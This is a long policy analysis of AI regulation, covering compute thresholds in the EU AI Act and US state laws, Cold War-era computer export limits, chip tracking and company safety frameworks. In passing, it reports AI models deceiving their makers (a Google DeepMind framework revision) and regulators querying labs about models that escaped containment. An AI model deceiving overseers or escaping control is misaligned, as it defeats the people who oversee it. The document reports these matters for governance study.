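Rules triggered by computing power should identify the developers with the largest training runs tolerably well until about 2031. Over thirty years, a fixed threshold would cover far too many models and still miss dangerous ones. If officials raise the threshold, they cover fewer models but miss more of the dangerous ones. American export controls on computers ran into this problem in the 1990s and never solved it.

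### The thresholds in current law

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the developer must also evaluate the model, test it against attackers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft and misuse. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

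California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their computing threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Both place their main duties on developers that also earn more than $500 million a year. Those developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

The European threshold is much easier to change than the American ones. The Commission can revise it through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The Commission's power to adopt such acts lasts until August 2029, then renews for five years at a time unless either body objects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds in statute. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every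 year on whether the definitions need updating, but it can't update them itself.

All three laws regulate models and their developers. A government could also track chips and data centres, keeping records of the hardware that someone could use to train a dangerous model. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did some of both by requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and very large computing clusters.

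### The dispute over the EU's number

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, had taken about five times that to train. By 2025 France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption that models above the threshold pose systemic risk, though the Act already allows a company to argue that its model is an exception. The Commission promised to brief governments that September.

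LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 made a review of the threshold one of the Commission's priorities for the year and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Enforcement began in August with the threshold unchanged. In November the Act's panel of independent scientists met in person for the first time and discussed its first areas of work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists testing methods, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but not the threshold.

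Critics who call the number outdated are right that the frontier has moved past it, but it is less clear that the number is outdated as a measure of danger. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 would be as capable as one trained with about 2.7 × 10^26 three years earlier, or five times what Gemini Ultra took. A model that barely crosses the line today is therefore probably more capable than any model that existed when legislators drew it. France and Germany would do better to argue that the models of 2023 turned out less dangerous than people had feared.

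### Too many models above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed computing thresholds. In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

Kumar and Manning's forecast assumes that the compute used for all AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In that period, each tenfold band of model size received roughly ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band held about the same number of models. As the largest models grow, more bands lie above a fixed compute threshold,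 so more models exceed it each year than the year before.

Going from 30 models to 165 by the end of 2028 takes about 37 new models a year. If tens of models did cross the line within months of April 2026, the count is probably running ahead of the median forecast. These counts are rough because many developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The number of models that carry legal duties in Europe will also differ from the worldwide count. Developers may offer some models only in China, and the Act may not cover image and video generators, but it could cover companies that substantially modify someone else's model.

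The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With 165 models, that would be between four and five models per person, including managers.

Compute can't keep growing 4.1-fold a year until 2056, since that would multiply it by more than 10^18. But chips would keep getting cheaper even if AI companies stopped increasing their spending. A high-end AI chip of 2023 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so at a rent of $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute each year, well below the 1.65-fold annual gain in chip efficiency that Kumar and Manning use, the same run would cost about $5,000 in 2056. A student project could then produce a model that the AI Act would presume to pose a systemic risk.

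### Dangerous models below the line

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, because they keep finding better training methods. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the requirement falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If an ability needs C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / r^t.

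Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP this year is the first that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If r is 3, a developer could reproduce this ability after five years with

10^26 / 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is about 1/24 of the EU's threshold. A hundred of the 2023 chips could do the training in four months. The computing power needed for the ability would drop below the EU's threshold after a little more than two years, or after less than seven months if r is 60. California and New York would have even less time, because their threshold is higher, at 10^26.

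If the requirement fell threefold a year for thirty years, it would reach about 5 × 10^11 FLOP, which a laptop can do in about a second. That is absurd, so progress must slow down long before then. But even if r were only 1.5, the requirement would fall nearly 200,000-fold, to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single 2023 chip could do in about two weeks. To keep the total fall under tenfold until 2056, r would have to stay below 1.08. Nothing keeps the compute needed for a dangerous model fairly steady the way physics does for the plutonium in a bomb.

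This may matter less than it seems, for two reasons. An ability that is dangerous when it first appears may become less so once defenders have better models. This is plausible for hacking, where defenders can find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit, but less plausible for biological weapons, because vaccines and treatments take years to develop. The largest training runs also usually produce a new ability first, so a threshold would usually catch the first model that has it, and regulators would have some warning before smaller developers caught up.

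That warning period may be shrinking. If AI has already tripled the speed of algorithmic progress, which is the top of Cotra's range for Anthropic, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold a year instead of threefold. An ability that first needed 10^26 FLOP would then drop below the EU's threshold in about eight months.

### Compute that the count leaves out

Changing the threshold would be enough if developers were only getting better at one kind of training. When legislators drafted the AI Act, 90% to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. More pre-training reliably gave a more capable model. In a 2025 essay written with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, argued that this relationship was breaking down.

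The main cause is reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The extra training likely took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clearer case. Reasoning training raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

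Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, creates a larger gap in the law. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Regulators typically count only the small model's own training. At the same ratio, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could be distilled into a nearly equal one using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under every threshold in current law. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models, but developers now distil their models routinely. Unlike the 2023 American order, the EU does count the compute a developer uses to generate training text with another model.

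A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. People get better results from the same model if they let it run longer on each question or connect it to tools such as a web browser, and neither adds to its training compute. Barnett points out that if a dangerous result requires a great deal of compute at run time, only large data centres could supply it. A government that tracked data centres would therefore still have some control.

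### American export controls on computers

From 1991 to 2006, the US government rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence to sell machines above a set limit to countries such as China and Russia, where weapons designers might use them. The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), and 190,000 by 2002. *Export Controls* (2002), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise.

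The government had to raise the limit. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1992 rule would have required a licence to send an ordinary office computer to China. But in 2001 the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons programme concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. Ordinary computers had caught up with the needs of weapons designers, which had hardly changed. Defence officials told GAO that they had set the 190,000 limit based on the market and what they thought they could control. Computers at or below that speed met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

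Buyers could also get around the limit by linking cheap computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already built linked systems of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS. One such system was at a research centre in India, a country subject to the limit. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective, but other evidence suggests they still had some effect. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that linked systems were harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that they were not equal to a single fast machine.

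The law required the president to justify every increase to Congress by assessing foreign supply, all the military uses of the newly released computers, and the effect on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses. The report behind the 2002 increase predicted that ten companies would soon be selling 32-processor servers that ran at the new limit. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department did not check it independently. When GAO contacted the ten companies that May, only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no market for such a powerful machine. Senior Commerce officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for a proper study.

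By then almost nobody defended the measure. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. In 2000 government experts and industry representatives agreed that it was outdated and invalid, because it depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved around the machine. But Congress had written MTOPS into a 1998 law. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he would prefer to end the controls but was keeping them because the law required it. In 2002 the Commerce Department said only a new statute could replace the measure. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 provisions.

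The measure changed in 2006, eleven years after the study. The United States and Japan had proposed a new formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, and its members accepted it unanimously. The president reported the change to Congress in February, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that his justification was again incomplete.

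The new formula left the problem of linked computers largely unsolved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that exporters add up all the processors in a machine if the links between them are specially designed. If the links are an industry standard, such as Ethernet, exporters count only the fastest single unit. One example in the guide, a Cray supercomputer with 4,096 processors, rates about 6.4. If someone used Ethernet to join 4,096 processors of the same speed, in units of four, the rating would be 0.006, about a thousand times lower. Cray's links did make the processors work together better, but not a thousand times better. The same exemption covered InfiniBand, a type of link now common in AI data centres.

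AI thresholds have a similar weakness. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions cheaper hardware and better algorithms as possible reasons. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. In the American case, the companies that wanted a higher limit had more data and more to gain than anyone who wanted a lower one.

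### Using compute as a first filter

Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful for picking out the models that deserve a closer look. Compute has three advantages that no ability test combines: developers decide on most of it before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is roughly comparable between companies.

The AI Act already works this way to some extent, because companies can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. Under the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. But someone has to notice the smaller model first, which is difficult for a unit of 36 people, particularly after the Commission set aside work on the criteria it would apply.

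Examining harmless models wastes time, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may go unexamined. That is a reason to keep the threshold low and make the first duty light, such as a notification and a standard set of tests. Heavier duties could then depend on the results. The EU could do much of this under its present law, and it would answer some of the French and German complaints without raising the threshold.

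### Thresholds relative to the frontier

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Even 36 staff could examine that many, and nobody would have to update the threshold.

But such a threshold rises with the market, as the MTOPS limit did, so models drop out of regulation without being any safer. If the largest run went from 5 × 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 10^27, and a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered. One company could exempt its rivals' models by training a much larger one. If the largest runs stopped growing, competitors would catch up and the list of covered models would lengthen every year. Regulators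 would also have to know the size of the largest run, which may have produced a model that a company uses only internally.

A computing threshold set relative to the largest current models therefore suits rules on problems that appear first in those models. It would work reasonably well if transformative AI were five years away and the leading companies were likely to reach it first. If the transition were slow and strong models were cheap and widespread, the threshold would cover the wrong models.

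### Triggers based on ability or on the company

A rule could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, whatever its training cost. This trigger is the closest to what legislators care about. The AI Act's basic definition of systemic risk already refers to "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used enough computing power. A description such as "gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon" should still make sense in 2056.

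Rules triggered by a model's abilities depend on tests, which go out of date quickly and come late. A thief can steal a model during training, so a duty to protect it should begin before anyone knows exactly what it can do. Compute is therefore still useful as an early trigger, with ability tests determining what happens next.

Rules can also apply to companies, as California's and New York's partly do through their $500 million revenue condition. A revenue threshold goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. If prices rise 2% a year, $500 million in 2056 will be worth about $276 million in today's money, a fall of less than half, while the compute needed for a given ability may fall 200,000-fold. Rules on companies can also cover models that a company keeps for internal use. Such models may already fall under the AI Act, according to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It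 to Be Bound by It*.

A revenue threshold would miss well-funded start-ups that have nothing to sell yet. A threshold for spending on AI research and development would cover them sooner, though accountants would have to agree on what counts. Neither would cover a small group that distils a dangerous model from a larger one. A company trigger is likely to last longest for duties that concern the whole organisation, such as security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Rules based on a model's abilities would also be needed for developers the company trigger doesn't cover.

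### Tracking chips and data centres

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, proposes preparing for a possible halt. Governments would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, watch chip production so that new chips go only there, and check that nobody trains a model above an agreed limit. Rival countries would inspect one another. This goes far beyond current law, but Barnett argues that governments would need most of the same arrangements just to slow development or steer it towards safer methods.

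AI hardware is easier to track than AI models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it afterwards. Copies of a model can spread without trace, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. By contrast, a small number of factories make nearly all advanced chips, and most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

Chip tracking would also become harder over time. Smuggled chips have no records, countries that expect restrictions may stockpile chips, and few will open military sites to inspectors. Developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to track ever smaller clusters, and Barnett thinks the approach would fail if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Restrictions on AI research would slow this process, but they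 are hard to verify and would be much less effective if AI did the research. Barnett is also reassured that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, but this is much less reassuring if transformative AI is thirty years away than if it is five.

Barnett warns that once chips are widespread, recovering them might be effectively impossible. This may be too pessimistic over thirty years, because chips wear out and become obsolete. A register that began with new chips in 2027 could cover most of the useful stock by the mid-2030s, even if many old chips were never found. If transformative AI arrived in 2031, the register would come too late to be more than a partial record of the newest hardware. It would be much more useful if the world had decided on restraint and had decades of enforcement ahead.

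Chip rules also need a measure, and their recent record is more encouraging than that of MTOPS. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and data transfer between chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower data transfer, which the rule did not cover. A year later the government dropped the data transfer limit and added a measure of computing speed per unit of chip area. The Commerce Department could make this change by regulation because no statute specified the measure, and it took one year, compared with eleven for MTOPS.

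### How compute thresholds do on the five tests

A compute threshold is a clear trigger, and companies know early whether it applies to them. It also becomes a worse proxy for danger over time, as large training runs become common and dangerous models take less compute to train. This is tolerable until 2031, especially at the EU's lower threshold, but by 2056 a fixed threshold would be worse than useless because it would occupy regulators with thousands of harmless models.

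The EU has strong legal power to update its threshold, since the Commission can move the number in either direction and add other indicators. But the Commission's hesitation since 2025 shows that legal power is not enough. California and New York have less room to adapt, because their number and their unit of measurement are both in statute, as MTOPS was. Legislators could make such rules easier to update by defining the dangerous abilities in law and leaving both the number and the measure to a regulator. They could also require the regulator to publish its own estimate each year of how much compute those abilities need. GAO's repeated complaints suggest that a duty to justify changes does little without staff to do the analysis.

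Compute thresholds are only partly independent of outside pressure. Once the number is set, officials have little room to favour a particular company, and less than they would if they judged case by case. But the choice of number is open to pressure, as the French and German campaign and the American computer industry's letter show. Regulators also depend on developers to report their own compute, and distillation and run-time compute make those reports harder to check.

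The European threshold is legally secure because repealing it would take the agreement of the Parliament and most member states, but the staff who enforce it are easier to cut. Without competent staff, the threshold could stay in law for decades, as OSHA's chemical limits have, while companies file reports that nobody has time to read.

European regulators already use compute thresholds to decide which developers to question, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about models that escaped their containment. If transformative AI is thirty years away, much of the thresholds' value would come from what officials learn while using them. A regulator that had measured both compute and ability since 2026 would know how quickly compute was becoming a less reliable guide to ability, and could judge when to stop relying on it.

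## Will AI companies' own safety frameworks last?

Today's safety frameworks are unlikely to matter much in 2056, because companies rewrite these documents often and most companies do not last thirty years. The practice of writing and publishing them is more likely to last, since California, New York and the European Union now require it. The frameworks matter more if transformative AI is five years away, because the companies closest to it would probably be ones that have already published theirs.

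### How a framework works

A framework lists dangerous abilities, a way of testing for each, and the precautions required once a model has it. The first entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Once a model might have this ability, Anthropic has to filter out dangerous requests, vet any users it exempts from the filters, pay outsiders to look for ways around them, and guard the model against theft. It first took these precautions in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, needed them.

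Other thresholds are harder to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, AI is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 9, and in a doubled year it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

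On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. A day earlier, its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both can be true, since the report covers a single model and the filing covers the company's whole research effort. METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up would have fallen just short of the threshold, so the outcome depended on Anthropic's own expectations, which outsiders cannot check.

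Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that they were meant to speed up safety work. If a company had promised not to train a model without certain precautions, its staff would hurry to build them. There is some evidence that public goals have this effect. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding more holes in its biological and chemical weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic assessed the result itself.

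### Three years of revisions

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, about one every four months. At that rate, it would be on roughly its ninetieth version in 2056. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and OpenAI replaced its first framework, from December 2023, in April 2025.

| Date | Company | Main change | Evidence or loosening? |
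|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests models fully every six months instead of three, and stops fixing the tests in advance | Both |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Plans for models that deceive their makers, but makes some precautions depend on rivals | Both |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion, and allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model | Loosening |
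| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stops promising to protect models from sophisticated insiders | Loosening |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation and sharpens its definitions | Evidence, and stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Stops promising to hold back unsafe models whatever its rivals do, but adds regular risk reports | Mostly loosening, based on a forecast |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds lower warning levels and a stronger security standard | Stricter |
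| April–July 2026 | Anthropic | Redefines its AI research threshold twice, and gives its trustees a say over outside reviewers | Both |

The October 2024 revision is the best example of a company learning from experience. Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that one set had not been designed to show the required safety margin. It argued that a three-month cycle led to rushed tests, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Evaluation bodies have also struggled with tests that go out of date. But Anthropic also doubled a deadline it had just missed, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to approve the change.

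In May 2025, Anthropic changed a security standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using one without filters. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it in 2024, when it wrote the standard.

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits itself only to the first. Its main reason is that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen",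 so it loosened its central promise because of something it expected to happen.

Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company probably couldn't provide the security the policy required for later models. These reasons rest more on experience than the first does.

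*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better on balance for companies to be honest about their constraints than to retain commitments they won't follow. It welcomes the new risk reports but warns that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The change also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise once doing so became difficult.

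The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. The most likely situation is probably a close race with at least one careless rival, and the policy lets Anthropic continue in that case. Even so, at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. The views of the people in charge seem to have mattered more than the text of the policy, which is reassuring only as long as those people stay.

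OpenAI's revision of April 2025 attracted more criticism at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, having earlier ruled out anything above "medium". The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating applied after safeguards and the new one applies before them. A clearer loosening is the clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, although the company promises to check that the risk has changed before doing so and to announce the decision.

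OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that the company would address it through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, since the old framework's most serious level described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. The harm from such a model would be hard to call minor. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges the new version better organised but hardly a commitment, because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

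The framework did produce a public warning in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber ability, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. The announcement gave governments and software makers early notice of a threat that no law required OpenAI to measure in this way.

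Google DeepMind has mostly made its framework stricter. It added manipulation to the risks it covers five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The two companies drew opposite conclusions from much the same research. In 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which are meant to catch risks earlier than its main thresholds do. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement.

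Almost every company reserves the right to revise its safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, compared twelve companies' policies. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy, while eight had conditions for halting development.

### How the law uses frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover how the company sets thresholds, tests for catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and manages the models it uses internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

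New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and now closely resembles the Californian law. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and report on them each year. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the company's own framework, but the final version left out the ban. Congress may still override both states' laws.

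The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, but signing gives it a recognised way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign that chapter must write a framework covering four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They set their own limits for acceptable risk in advance, give the framework to the AI Office and reassess it at least once a year.

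### Following a policy you can rewrite

Suppose a company's framework promises an outside test before each release, and a rival launches a better model the week before the test is due. Under SB 53, the company can't skip the test while its framework requires it, but it can amend the framework, release the model, and publish the amended version with the reasons for the change up to 30 days later.

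The duty still has some value, because a company that breaks its policy without announcing a change is breaking the law, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Companies also have to give reasons for each change, which lets outsiders compare those reasons with what happened. However, the $1 million fine is small. It is about 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company covered, with revenue of just over $500 million.

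The duty also gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep promises modest, and companies have begun to write separate documents for regulators. Anthropic's policy leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet Californian and European law, while its older framework also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. The documents written for regulators promise less, but they are the ones the state can most easily enforce. SB 53 partly closes this gap by banning false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to claims a company makes elsewhere.

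The European Code avoids some of this because companies don't choose the list of risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on harmful manipulation. A company can still set a generous limit for that risk, but it can't leave it out.

American states could strengthen their laws without adding much burden by letting companies tighten their frameworks immediately but delaying any loosening until 90 days after publication. This rule would have caused Anthropic little difficulty in 2024, when its changes were mostly sensible. It would also have stopped the company from relaxing its security standard in the week before the standard applied.

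### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
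- an internal team to check those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), "almost like a constitution". In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

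The Accord fills a gap, because none of the three companies' frameworks had required a regular outside check on everything the company does. But each company hires its own auditor, and the same arrangement let software makers look for lenient laboratories under the Common Criteria. The company also decides what its controls are for, and the auditor judges whether they work.

Earlier pledges to the White House had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises made under President Biden in 2023. The average score was 52% overall, but only 17% for protecting models from theft. The true figures may be higher, because the paper could score only what companies disclosed. The Accord could do better because it has dates, but a later president would have little reason to enforce an agreement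 so closely tied to Trump. It might matter most if Congress made its measures law, which the signers suggested could eventually happen.

### Two industries that regulated themselves

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs an American commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspects and grades each plant. Chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare.

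The industry's insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. INPO can also take its criticism to a plant owner's board. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators had slept on duty. INPO, which had criticised the plant for years, told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the top executives left in 1988.

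Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by around 2000. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the regulator also became stricter after 1979, and every company joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining, even though both INPO and the regulator had been inspecting the plant.

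The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme does allow a comparison. American manufacturers adopted it in 1988, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands. Members had to follow principles and management practices, but for its first decade or so the programme did not require outside inspections, publish each company's results or expel anyone. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal data on toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members. Some companies probably joined for the reputation.

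Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that the programme raised pollution at members' plants, but that it cut accidents there by about two thirds. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. AI companies may likewise guard well against theft of their models, which would end their lead, but do less about harms that would fall mainly on other people.

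INPO was stronger because it inspected every plant, could hold executives accountable for failure, and was backed by a regulator that could close a reactor. Its members also had good reason to want one another to succeed, because a serious accident anywhere could have ended nuclear power in the United States, and federal law makes every reactor owner contribute to the compensation. Most utilities were regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by showing their methods to one another.

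AI companies share some of that common fate, since one disaster could bring harsh laws for all of them. But they compete directly for customers and researchers, and few would let a rival's engineers examine their training methods. Independent evaluators working inside each company, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, are more realistic than inspection by rivals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation requiring such evaluators, audits, and limits on the speed of development. Amodei has a commercial reason to want his rivals under the same rules, but INPO's history supports legal requirements, because voluntary inspection worked best with a regulator behind it.

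### Who would hold the commitments in 2056?

Most public companies disappear within a couple of decades. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009. About half were gone after a decade, whatever their age or industry, often because another company had bought them. With a half-life of 10.5 years, the chance that a company survives for t years is

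S(t) = 2^(−t/10.5).

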